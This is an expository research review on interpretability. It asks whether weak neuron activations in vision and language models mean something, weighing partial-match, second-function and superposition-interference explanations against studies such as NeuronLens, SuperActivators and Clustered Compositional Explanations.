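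Retraining only the classifier's last layer on balanced data from these clusters raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On a dataset that paired land birds and water birds with matching backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%.

So mid-level activations contain information that is missing from the top examples, at least in output neurons. But a score near zero is not a weak activation in our sense, because it lies in the middle of a range that extends far in both directions. O'Mahony and colleagues left neurons inside the network for future work. The associations they found are also related to the class, since the training data linked them to it, which makes them more like snow behind a husky than a chihuahua on a sofa.

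### NeuronLens

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) present the most ambitious version of the second-function view in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They argue that a single neuron in a language model can represent several concepts, each in its own range of activation. Their method, NeuronLens, finds the range for each concept and intervenes only within that range.

The concepts are mostly the classes of standard text datasets. AG-News, for example, sorts news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The models are BERT and GPT-2, both trained further on these tasks, and Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model that gets only a few examples in its prompt. The procedure has four steps:

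1. Run texts from each class through the model and record every neuron's activation near the end of the network.
2. For each neuron and class, calculate the average activation μ and the standard deviation σ.
3. Assign the class the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ. The default τ of 2.5 covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution.
4. To erase the class, select the neurons with the largest average activations for it, ignoring sign, and set each one to zero whenever its activation falls within the range.

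The distributions are close to bell-shaped. In Llama, between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset, had a cumulative distribution that differed from a normal one by at most 10 percentage points.

Haider and colleagues also compared texts from different parts of a neuron's activation range. For neuron 1525 in Llama, which they associate with science and technology, texts near the average were about microchips, those near the upper limit leaned towards business, and those near the lower limit leaned towards world news and sports. This evidence is weak. A language model identified the themes after being told the classes and where in the range the texts came from, whereas the person who labelled pictures for the curve detector could not see the activations. Also, one of the texts described as leaning towards sports was about genetically altered mice that could run like marathon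 racers.

### Erasing a range or a whole neuron

The main evidence is a comparison with setting the same neurons to zero for every input. The table shows how much accuracy fell on average, in percentage points, on the erased class and on the other classes.

| Model and dataset | Erased class: whole neuron | Erased class: range only | Other classes: whole neuron | Other classes: range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
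| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Both methods erase the chosen class about equally well, but erasing only the range usually does less damage to the other classes. In Llama, the damage is still severe. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other classes. The range method did more damage in one case, GPT-2 on AG-News, where confidence in the correct answer for the other classes fell by 22 points, compared with 16 for the whole-neuron method.

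The range method also did less harm to Llama's general abilities. Erasing ranges raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.0 to about 8, while erasing whole neurons raised it to between 11.6 and 12.8. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 53% with ranges and fell to between 51% and 53% with whole neurons.

The method worked better on narrower concepts. Erasing "they" from Llama lowered accuracy on the other pronouns by 9 points with the range method and by 40 with the whole-neuron method. The range method also suppressed "they" more. These results are useful for practical editing.

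These results are much weaker evidence that ranges have separate functions, because most of the pattern follows from the experiment's design. About 98.8% of the erased class's activations lie within its range, so the two methods do almost the same thing on that class's texts. On other texts, the range method sets to zero only some of the activations that the other method does, so we would expect it to do less damage as long as the classes' distributions differ at all.

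Haider and colleagues' gentler interventions suggest the same thing. One of them, adaptive dampening, sets activations at the centre of the range to zero but lets those at its edges keep half their value. For one DBPedia-14 class, this lowered accuracy on the other classes by 21.5 points. Replacing every activation in the range with a fixed average lowered it by 55.1 points, and doing so for whole neurons lowered it by 68.5. Since the first two methods used the same range, much of the side effect seems to depend on how drastic the intervention is. To test whether the location of the range matters, one could set an equally large random sample of the other classes' activations to zero and compare the drop in accuracy.

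### How much the classes overlap

If each concept had its own range, the distributions for different classes would overlap little. Haider and colleagues measured the overlap with AUROC, the probability that a random text from one class activates a neuron more than a random text from another. An AUROC of 0.5 means the neuron can't separate the classes, and 0 or 1 means it separates them perfectly. The table gives the share of comparisons with an overlap below 25%, then the share with an overlap above 75%.

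| Model | DBPedia-14 | Emotions | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.9% / 3.8% | 56.1% / 11.8% | 52.3% / 12.9% |
| GPT-2 | 66.7% / 9.4% | 22.0% / 25.9% | 22.9% / 24.4% |
| Llama | 26.8% / 23.7% | 4.4% / 41.7% | 17.9% / 28.1% |

The classes are fairly distinct in BERT, but not in Llama. On the Emotions dataset, 76% of Llama's comparisons had an overlap of more than half. BERT and GPT-2 had extra training to separate these classes and Llama did not, so some of the separation may come from that training, though the models differ in other ways too.

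Even when overlap is low, one class's range can contain many of another class's activations. Suppose two classes have equally wide normal distributions, and we calculate overlap as 2 × (1 − AUROC), treating the class with the higher average as the positive class. An overlap of 25% then means the averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. With τ at 2.5, about 81% of the second class's activations still fall within the first class's range. That share drops to 31% when the averages are three standard deviations apart, which is an overlap of about 3%. This may be why erasing a range in Llama does so much damage to other classes. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions still partly overlap and that their method can't completely separate the concepts.

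### Low values and shifted averages

NeuronLens is also less relevant to weak activations than its name suggests. Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Unlike the output of a ReLU, a coordinate can be negative, and a large negative value can matter as much as a large positive one. If a coordinate ranges from −5 to 5, a value of −4 is low but not weak. Weak activations are those near zero, so the bottom of a concept's range may be a strong activation.

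Such coordinates may also be harder to interpret than ordinary neurons. Oikarinen and Weng's best descriptions of ordinary neurons had an average correlation of 0.35 with the neurons' activations, while their best descriptions of hidden-state coordinates averaged only 0.15. These results come from the last block of an image model with an architecture similar to that of these language models.

Finally, a coordinate can have different averages for different classes without having a different function for each. For example, a coordinate that tracked how much a text was about money would probably have a high average for business news, a middling one for technology and a low one for sports. Each class would have its own bell-shaped distribution, even though the coordinate represented only one thing.

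We should expect shifted averages near the end of these models in any case. In GPT-2 and Llama, the researchers recorded activations at the point where the model was about to produce the class label, and the hidden state there has to differ between classes for the model to give different answers. In GPT-2's early layers, the distributions for different classes overlapped heavily, and distinct ones started to appear only around the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers.

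## The view that a weak activation is interference from other features

On the interference view, the inputs that weakly activate a neuron need not have anything in common, because the neuron can fire for any mix of other features whose small contributions add up to more than its threshold. If weak activations are instead partial matches or serve a second function, the inputs that cause them share something, such as an imperfect curve or a dog.

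### How overlap produces a false activation

We can picture the activations of a layer as an arrow in a space with m dimensions, one for each number in the layer. In the model that Elhage and colleagues use, each feature has its own direction in this space. A feature that is present with strength xⱼ adds xⱼ times its direction wⱼ to the arrow, so the layer as a whole holds the sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

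To recover the strength of feature i, the next layer can take the product wᵢ·h. If every direction has length 1, the result is

xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the correct answer and the sum is interference. The overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for two identical ones. Only m directions can all be at right angles to each other, so a network with more features than dimensions can't avoid some overlap. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m, so the overlaps can be small.

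A neuron that detects feature i does the same calculation, with wᵢ as its weights, and then applies its threshold.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network arranged the five feature directions, labelled A to E here in order, like the points of a pentagon. A's overlap is 0.31 with its neighbours, B and E, and −0.81 with C and D. So when only B is present, A's readout is 0.31 instead of zero. Networks of this kind learned a threshold that cuts off such values, and lengthened the directions to compensate. An idealised version multiplies each readout by 1.45 and then subtracts 0.45.

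| What is present | A's readout | A's output |
|---|---|---|
| A at full strength | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A at half strength | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| A at 0.3 of full strength | 0.30 | 0 |
| B only | 0.31 | 0 |
| C only | −0.81 | 0 |
| B and E together | 0.62 | 0.45 |

The threshold removes all the interference that any single feature can cause, but it also removes A when A is faint. It fails when both of A's neighbours are present, because their contributions add up and bring A's output to nearly half its maximum. With features this rare, two or more of the five appear together in only about 8% of inputs, so the network rarely makes such errors. If the features were common, the errors would outweigh the benefit of storing more features.

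*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network in which training reduced interference but left the outputs for active features at only about 81% of their correct value. The network uses shared neurons to handle 100 features, each active 2% of the time. The paper's explanation for the low outputs is that smaller outputs leak less into those of the inactive features, which are far more numerous. The network was trained with an error measure that penalizes large mistakes heavily, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other networks.

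In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found signs of superposition in real language models, mainly in the early layers. Many neurons there respond to a large number of unrelated phrases, and the model identifies a phrase such as "social security" from a combination of several neurons. They also looked for the large weights and negative biases that toy networks use to filter interference, and concluded from these that the first quarter of the models' layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

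Superposition can also make a neuron's unwanted responses strong. In another experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a network stored ten very rare features in five neurons by giving each feature its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron helped store four features. Such a neuron is polysemantic in the ordinary sense, and its top examples could include all four features. The interference view applies best to a neuron whose weights mostly match one feature and overlap only slightly with many others.

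### How large the interference is

Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions, its features have random directions, and twenty features other than the neuron's own are present, each with strength 1. The overlap between two random directions averages zero, and its square averages 1/512. The variances of independent contributions add, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(20/512), or about 0.2. The neuron's own feature contributes 1 at full strength, so typical interference is about a fifth of that.

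*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses nearly the same formula. It treats interference as normally distributed, with a variance equal to the number of active features times their mean squared strength times the mean squared overlap. The mean squared overlap approaches 1/m when features greatly outnumber the m dimensions. If the 20 features had strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, the standard deviation would rise to 0.23.

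Some evidence suggests that overlaps in real models are about this size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that overlaps between the directions language models use to score each possible next word or word fragment shrink with width roughly as 1/√m. But these directions belong to the model's last step, and neurons in its middle layers could differ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the 1/m figure for squared overlaps assumes directions spread about evenly through the space.

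Training also limits how much interference builds up. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and ignored the rest, even though all were equally common and important. The networks represented every feature only above a certain width, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

### Why rare features make it worse

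Interference of 0.2 may seem harmless next to a signal of 1. But the neuron's own feature is usually rare, while some interference is present in almost every input. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from a real network. They assume that

- the feature is present in 0.1% of inputs, always at full strength;
- interference is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every input;
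- interference doesn't depend on whether the feature is present.

Interference alone exceeds 0.4, or two standard deviations, in 2.3% of inputs. Above that level, false activations outnumber true ones by about 23 to 1. It exceeds 0.8, or four standard deviations, in only 0.003% of inputs, so above 0.8 true activations outnumber false ones by about 30 to 1. (The ratio is closer to 27 to 1 if we allow for true activations that interference pulls below 0.8.)

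The contrast is even sharper within separate activation bands, which is how a researcher sampling across the neuron's range would see it.

| Activation | Inputs without the feature | Inputs with the feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 13.6% | 0.0001% | 100,000 false to 1 true |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.1% | 0.002% | 1,000 false to 1 true |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.13% | 0.014% | 10 false to 1 true |
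| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.003% | 0.034% | 11 true to 1 false |
| Above 1.0 | 0.00003% | 0.05% | 1,700 true to 1 false |

Each increase of 0.1 in the activation multiplies the odds that the feature is present by about 12, and the odds are even at an activation of about 0.78. The neuron is constructed to detect only this feature, but a researcher could look at hundreds of inputs from the middle of its range without finding the feature once, and might reasonably conclude that the neuron has no single meaning. A detector for a single feature can therefore look consistent at high activations and random at low ones.

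Most of the neuron's activations are still false if it has a threshold. If it outputs zero for values below 0.4 and subtracts 0.4 from the rest, it is inactive on about 97.6% of inputs, but 96% of its remaining activations occur when the feature is absent. These false activations average about 0.07, compared with about 0.6 when the feature is present, so most of them are weak.

Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. With five other active features instead of 20, or with 2,048 dimensions instead of 512, the standard deviation of the interference halves to 0.1, and true activations above 0.4 outnumber false ones by 30 to 1. If the feature occurs in 5% of inputs, true activations above 0.4 outnumber false ones by about 2 to 1 even with the original amount of interference. Varying the feature's strength matters less. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, there are more true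 weak activations, but false activations between 0.4 and 0.6 still outnumber true ones by about 100 to 1.

The number of active features in a real network and how often each occurs are mostly unknown, so the argument shows only that interference could account for most weak activations.

The shape of a neuron's activation distribution can't rule out interference. The distribution for the curve detector 3b:379 falls exponentially, which is slower than the tail of a normal distribution. But the amount of interference varies between inputs, because a busy picture contains more active features than a plain one, and mixing normal distributions of different widths can produce an exponential tail.

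### SuperActivators

*SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliably weak and strong activations indicate that a concept is present, using concept vectors rather than neurons. A concept vector is a direction in a model's internal state that researchers associate with a concept such as "car" or "joy", often by training a simple classifier on labelled examples. The activation of a token (a patch of an image or a piece of a word) is the dot product of its internal state and the concept vector, the same kind of readout as wᵢ·h.

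The study used four image and three text datasets. The image models were CLIP and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, and the text models were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-Embedding-4B and the same Llama model. For each concept, the researchers compared the activations of tokens inside the labelled region, such as the patches that show a car, with those of tokens from inputs without the concept.

When the concept was absent, activations were roughly normally distributed around zero, as we would expect from interference. Most activations with the concept present fell in much the same range, but a small share were far higher. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens in this extreme tail SuperActivators. Most inputs that contained the concept had at least one token with an activation well above the usual range.

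They turned this into a detection rule:

1. Collect the activations of all tokens inside the concept's labelled regions in a validation set.
2. Set a threshold that only the top few per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Report the concept as present in a new input if any of its tokens exceeds the threshold.

They chose the percentage and the model layer separately for each concept, using the validation set. They then compared the rule with alternatives such as averaging over all tokens, using only the last token, or asking the Llama model whether the concept was present. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the rule scored 0.83 and the best alternative 0.69. This 14-point gain was tied for the largest with the gain on Pascal, another image dataset. The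 gain was 13 points on a sarcasm dataset and only one point on CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered shapes where the best alternative already scored 0.99.

Detection usually worked best when the threshold admitted only the strongest 5–10% of activations on tokens that people had labelled as showing the concept. Admitting weaker activations from those tokens made detection worse. On a second sarcasm dataset, however, the best threshold admitted about 40%. Features learned by sparse autoencoders, which already limit how many units are active, also did best with a larger share than usual.

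This fits the interference view, but part of the result follows from the detection rule. One token above the threshold is enough to report the concept, so every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If an image has 100 patches, and each has an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold when the concept is absent, the chance of a false alarm is 87%. Such a rule needs an extreme threshold even if weaker activations carry some information. Averaging all the tokens did worse, scoring 0.55 on COCO, but averaging over a whole photograph also dilutes the signal from a small object.

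The overlap may also have causes other than interference. A patch of plain car door may contain little evidence of a car, in which case its weak activation is a partial match. The study's project page, on the research site DebugML, attributes the strong tail to attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, which turns small differences between tokens into large ones over successive layers. The proof assumes idealised attention, but it suggests that weak activations could come from tokens that this process has not amplified.

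Applying the result to neurons requires more caution. Researchers choose a concept vector to match their own labels, and the network may not use that exact direction, so the mismatch could cause some of the overlap. The network may also use an activation that is poor evidence on its own that a person is in the picture, because later layers receive thousands of activations at once and can combine many pieces of weak evidence, whereas this rule relies on a single token.

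### Features that occur together

The main objection to treating weak activations as noise is that real features are not independent. If two features often occur together and their directions overlap, one interferes with the other in the same way every time. The interference then carries information, and the weak activations it causes could easily look like a second function of the neuron.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a small network. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained the network to compress and reconstruct these lists. Because each word was a feature, they could separate a word's own contribution to its reconstruction from interference by other words.

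In these experiments, interference often helped the network reconstruct a word. When "December" and "Christmas" were both in a passage, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The effect was stronger for "Beatles". The network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages the reconstruction captured more than half of the variation in whether the word appeared. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages that contained "Beatles".

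A neuron that reads out "Christmas" in such a network might fire weakly for passages that mention only December. A reader of those passages could describe the response to December as a second function of the neuron, or as a partial match to a broader feature such as winter holidays. Either way, the activations would not be random, even though overlapping directions caused them.

The reply is that the threshold still removes much of this interference when the neuron's own feature is absent. Prieto and colleagues found that words related to the Beatles raised the pre-activation for "Beatles", but a negative bias and a ReLU suppressed false positives when those words appeared without "Beatles". Related features can therefore strengthen a true activation without causing many false ones. In a network with 800 dimensions, the researchers could recover the 522 most frequent words without a threshold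 and another 4,073 with one.

The amount of consistent interference also depends on the network. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to place features that occur together at right angles, which removes the interference between them, and placed them side by side only when there were too few dimensions for that. In the word experiment, related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. Since developers commonly train language models with such a penalty, consistent interference seems likely in real models too.

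Interference that carries information may still not be useful to the network. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two learned features by multiplying their overlap, how often they are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. The same total can therefore come from frequent weak interactions or rare strong ones. They call a positive total constructive, but note that this alone doesn't mean the interaction improves the model's behaviour.

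Training the same network twice could separate random interference from the consistent kind. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) did this for the weights that connect features in toy networks, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note on preliminary experiments. Useful weights were similar in both networks, while interference weights were unrelated. In their more realistic cases, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would also have discarded useful ones.

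The same comparison could work for weak activations. If a snow neuron responds weakly to dogs in one network, and the matching neuron in a separately trained network doesn't, the response is probably an accident of how the first network arranged its features. If both neurons respond to dogs, random interference is an unlikely explanation. But consistent interference would also appear in both networks, because both learn from data in which dogs and snow occur together. Distinguishing consistent interference from a second function would require evidence that later layers use the response to dogs.

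## Whether weakly activating inputs have anything in common

The inputs that weakly activate a neuron should have something in common, unless the activations are interference. Researchers have looked for what they share by comparing each part of a neuron's activation range with pictures whose contents are labelled, and by asking people to judge pictures that activate a neuron less than its top examples.

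### Fitting a label to each part of the range

The most thorough attempt to use labelled pictures is La Rosa and colleagues' method, Clustered Compositional Explanations. It extends Network Dissection, which uses pictures in which people have marked the area of each concept, such as "sky" or "door". Network Dissection finds the concept whose area best overlaps with the area where the neuron is most active. Mu and Andreas later replaced single concepts with short logical formulas, such as "street AND NOT car". Both methods looked only at the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues covered the whole range in three steps:

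1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every picture and discard the zeros.
2. Sort the remaining activations into five clusters with K-means, an algorithm that puts each number in the group with the nearest average. Each cluster is then an activation band.
3. For each band, search for the formula of up to three concepts, joined by OR, AND or AND NOT, that best overlaps with the positions in the band.

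The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ S(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ S(x)|

Here M(x) is the set of positions in picture x where the activation lies within the band, S(x) is the set of positions where the formula holds, and both sums run over all the pictures. If a band covers 300 positions, the formula covers 200, and 100 positions are in both, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25.

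Mu and Andreas's search took about an hour per neuron for a single band. La Rosa and colleagues cut this to under two minutes by estimating the best IoU each formula could reach and skipping those with estimates that were too low. They mainly studied the last layer of ResNet18, a small image classifier trained to recognise places, using labelled scenes from the ADE20K dataset. Overlap scores followed a similar pattern in three other networks and with a second set of labelled pictures.

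The five clusters cover unequal parts of the range. For the idealised neuron with a million exponentially distributed firings, K-means would put about 45% of the firings in the lowest cluster, which would end at 4% of the neuron's maximum. The next three clusters would end at about 10%, 17% and 29% of the maximum, and the top cluster would hold the strongest 2% of firings. If real neurons are similar, three of the five clusters lie entirely below the 20% cutoff that some other studies use for weak activations.

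### The control with untrained networks

In the lowest bands, the best formula was often a list of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and many neurons had the same one. La Rosa and colleagues concluded that the search returns these labels by default when a band has no specific content, rather than because the neurons detect colours, and they called such bands "unspecialized". Their evidence was that every cluster got a label of this kind when they ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are random.

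The table shows how common default labels were among 128 randomly chosen neurons in ResNet18, which uses a ReLU, and in a DenseNet161 layer without one. The last two columns give averages for ResNet18.

| Cluster | Default labels, ResNet18 | Default labels, DenseNet161 | IoU | Share of the band's positions that the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% | 0.27 | 54% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% | 0.15 | 49% |
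| 3 | 1% | 95% | 0.12 | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 0.10 | 25% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% | 0.09 | 22% |

In DenseNet161, activations can be negative, so those near zero fall in the middle clusters, which have the default labels. Strongly negative activations usually have specific labels, as strongly positive ones do. So activations seem to lose their specific content near zero rather than at the bottom of the range.

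These figures give some support to both sides. In the idealised neuron, slightly over half of all firings would fall in bands with default labels. But the third cluster would lie between 10% and 17% of the maximum, and almost all ResNet18 neurons had a specific label in that cluster. On this evidence, an activation at 15% of the maximum is not generally noise.

But a specific label doesn't describe everything in its band. Even in the highest cluster, the label covered only 22% of the positions on average. The default labels covered more because colours take up more of a picture, which is also why the lowest cluster has the best IoU even though its labels are the least informative.

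### Why a default label proves little

IoU favours labels that cover about as much area as the band. Suppose the lowest band takes up a third of all positions, and black, blue and grey together take up half. If the band and the colours are unrelated, they will share a sixth of the positions and together cover two-thirds, which gives an IoU of 0.25. This is close to the average of 0.27 for the lowest cluster.

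Suppose that dogs take up 1% of all positions and that the neuron responds to every one of them with an activation in this band. "Dog" would still have an IoU of only 0.01/0.33, or 0.03, far below the colours. No concept that took up less than about 8% of the positions could have a higher IoU than the colours, however reliably the neuron responded to it.

The search could still have added a concept such as "dog" to a list of colours. La Rosa and colleagues looked for labels that start with a default part and end with another concept, and found them in at most 3% of any ResNet18 cluster. But adding a third colour to a label will usually increase overlap more than adding "dog", so the rarity of these mixed labels is only weak evidence against a second function.

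The 93% figure therefore makes it unlikely that the lowest band mostly tracks something large and common, such as sky, but it doesn't rule out a response to something small or rare. It also doesn't rule out a response to partial matches. If a neuron detects windmills, half-hidden windmills may reliably fall in its lowest band and still make up a tiny part of it.

The control also has a weakness, because random weights don't produce random activations. An untrained neuron still responds to the same picture in the same way each time, and its response may well depend on colour or brightness. Some of the colour labels could therefore be accurate in both trained and untrained networks. Shuffling a trained neuron's activations among the pictures would be a cleaner control, since it would break any connection between the activations and what the pictures show while keeping the bands the same size.

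La Rosa and colleagues also hid everything in each picture except the area that the label covered, and compared the neuron's activations in the band before and after. The average similarity was 0.64 for the lowest cluster and 0.58 for the highest, where 1 means the same pattern. The lowest cluster's higher score doesn't make the default labels more convincing, because a list of colours leaves much more of a picture visible than an object does.

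### From general concepts to specific ones

Above the bands with default labels, La Rosa and colleagues found that lower bands tend to have labels for general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and higher bands for more specific objects. They call this progressive specialization. One neuron, for example, had labels for streets in increasingly specific settings. Within each picture, lower activations tended to surround the object that caused the highest ones.

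This looks like good evidence for partial matches, since a building of any kind partly matches a particular kind of building. But I can see two other possible explanations for the pattern.

The first is the enlargement of the activation maps. A map from the last layer is much coarser than the picture, so the method has to enlarge it before comparing it with the labels. If the method interpolates, it puts intermediate values between a strong activation and a neighboring zero. Every strongly activating object then gets a ring of weaker activations, whatever is around it.

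The second is again the size of the bands. Lower bands take up more positions, so large concepts such as sky have an advantage there. La Rosa and colleagues argued that this could not be the whole explanation. When they widened the range of activations, colour labels became more common and object labels less common, although colours and objects have similar average areas. They also got different kinds of labels from equally large slices at the top and bottom of the range. The first point is weaker than the second because an average area ignores how often a concept appears, and colours are the most frequent concepts in the data, according to La Rosa's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*.

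Even if the change in labels is real, the neuron may compute the same thing in every band. Suppose a neuron adds up evidence with a weight of 1.0 for windmills, 0.3 for buildings and 0.1 for sky. Windmills will dominate its highest band, buildings a lower one and sky the lowest, so the method will produce three labels for a single weighted sum. Oikarinen and Weng prefer to describe neurons with weighted sums for roughly this reason. They believe one sum can describe a neuron about as completely as five separate formulas, and much more simply.

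When La Rosa and colleagues used 10 or 15 clusters instead of five, many labels repeated across clusters, and fewer than 30% were new. We would expect more new labels if neurons had many narrow bands with separate functions.

### The rise from 31% to 85% polysemantic

Some neurons had labels with no obvious connection. Neuron 368, for instance, had windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of the neurons to be polysemantic. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the highest activations, had found 31%.

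According to the thesis, the count ignored default labels. Including them could have inflated the higher figure, because "black OR blue OR sky" has little to do with windmills. A neuron counted as polysemantic if any of its other labels combined unrelated concepts, and otherwise as having a single meaning.

This rule also inflates the figure because a neuron with more labels has more chances to fail. Suppose that 31% of labels in every band combine unrelated concepts, as in the highest band, and that the labels are independent. The chance that at least one of five labels does so is then 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Excluding default labels, a ResNet18 neuron has about 3.7 labels on average, which still gives a chance of about 75%. Most of the rise could therefore occur even if lower bands were no more mixed than the highest one.

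Labels for the same neuron are probably not independent, which would make the expected rise smaller. But the paper's definition also requires the labels of different bands to be related, which would make the rise larger. A judge who looks only at the top band compares up to three concepts, while one who looks at all the bands without default labels compares about 11.

La Rosa and colleagues warn that the judgement is subjective and that the numbers are only an indication. Different people also judged the two sets of neurons, which makes the comparison less reliable. The thesis also seems to credit Mu and Andreas with finding that 85% of neurons had a single meaning, which would leave 15% polysemantic instead of 31%. I would treat the 85% as a sign that a neuron's full range usually contains some odd labels, not as an estimate of how many neurons have a second function.

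### Pictures from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%

*CLIP-Dissect* has a simpler check in its appendix. It took some of the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 neurons that its method described best and sampled pictures at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each neuron's activations. As we saw earlier, the descriptions fitted the top 0.1% well but not the wider samples. The fit declined less for colours and other simple properties than for complex concepts.

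The researchers thought this was partly because their dataset contained few pictures of each complex concept. A rough calculation supports this explanation. ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures include 50 of each class, or 0.1%. If a neuron detected one class perfectly, all the pictures of that class would be in its top 0.1%, and the other 98% of its top 5% would have to show something else. Colours are common enough to avoid this problem.

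These samples also don't extend very far down the neuron's activation range. If every picture activated the neuron to some degree and activation strengths fell off exponentially, the top 1% would start at about 43% of the maximum and the top 5% at about 28%. A description can therefore stop fitting long before activations become weak by most definitions. This counts against the description, but it doesn't show whether the remaining pictures have something else in common.

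### Whether people can recognise less extreme pictures

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people understand neurons from their top examples. Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine from the opposite end of its range, then had to choose which of two new pictures activated the neuron more. When the new pictures also came from the extremes, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine vision models, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

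The researchers then repeated the experiment for two of the models, keeping the same examples but using less extreme new pictures, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. It fell almost to chance when the examples were images from feature visualization instead of photographs. The neurons that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions.

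The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.28 million, so nearly 13,000 pictures activate the neuron more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. A single class contains only about a tenth as many, so even a neuron that detected one class perfectly would again have no matching pictures left at that level. The two new pictures were also closer to each other in activation than the previous two, which makes the choice harder whatever the neuron does.

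Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether the harder task was fair, since the examples wouldn't help with the new pictures if a neuron had one function at the top of its range and another lower down. They thought this unlikely because the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. I don't find this convincing. A feature that is present in 0.1% of pictures adds a bump too small to notice, so a neuron can have several functions, or one function and plenty of interference, and still have a smooth distribution.

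A later experiment suggests that even the easy version overstates what people understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. They expected participants to do no better than guessing, which would give 50%. But people chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, which has a different architecture, and both results were clearly above chance.

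Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination. Participants could still see the pictures the neuron responded to least, and could reject whichever new picture looked more like them. If they are right, people's 83% accuracy for ResNet-50 in the original experiment is only 23 percentage points better than they could do without any strong examples.

Alternatively, the middle-ranked pictures may have contained faint traces of the neuron's feature, a possibility that matters more here. I think elimination is more likely, because middle-ranked pictures should have little to do with most neurons. But the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Replacing the middle-ranked pictures with ones chosen for a different neuron would distinguish them, since people could still use elimination but the traces would be gone.

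Neither experiment tested whether less extreme pictures resemble one another. Zimmermann and colleagues compared them with the top examples, and Colin and colleagues used them as examples to help participants recognise the top ones. If a neuron responded most strongly to snow, and to dogs at the 95th percentile, participants who had seen only snow would do badly on the dog pictures, even though those pictures obviously have something in common.

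### Patterns that these tests would miss

A method that chooses from a list of concepts can find only what is on the list. A band full of slightly flattened curves would have no matching label in a dataset that marks objects, parts, scenes and colours. The hand labels for the curve detector had the same limitation.

In O'Mahony and colleagues' experiment with drawn shapes, for example, several of the pictures with middling scores for "square" had their shape on the left. The usual labels would not capture this. The researchers knew to look for it because they had arranged the training pictures themselves. They found the same pattern even when the link between shape and position was weak enough to improve the network's accuracy on a fair test, so a shared property like this need not show up as a fault.

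People can also see a common property that isn't there. In a crowdsourced test of *CLIP-Dissect*, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well descriptions matched the ten pictures that activated a neuron most. The method's descriptions averaged 3.57, but descriptions chosen at random still averaged 2.61. If random descriptions seem to partly fit a neuron's strongest examples, a vague label for its weakest ones deserves even less trust.

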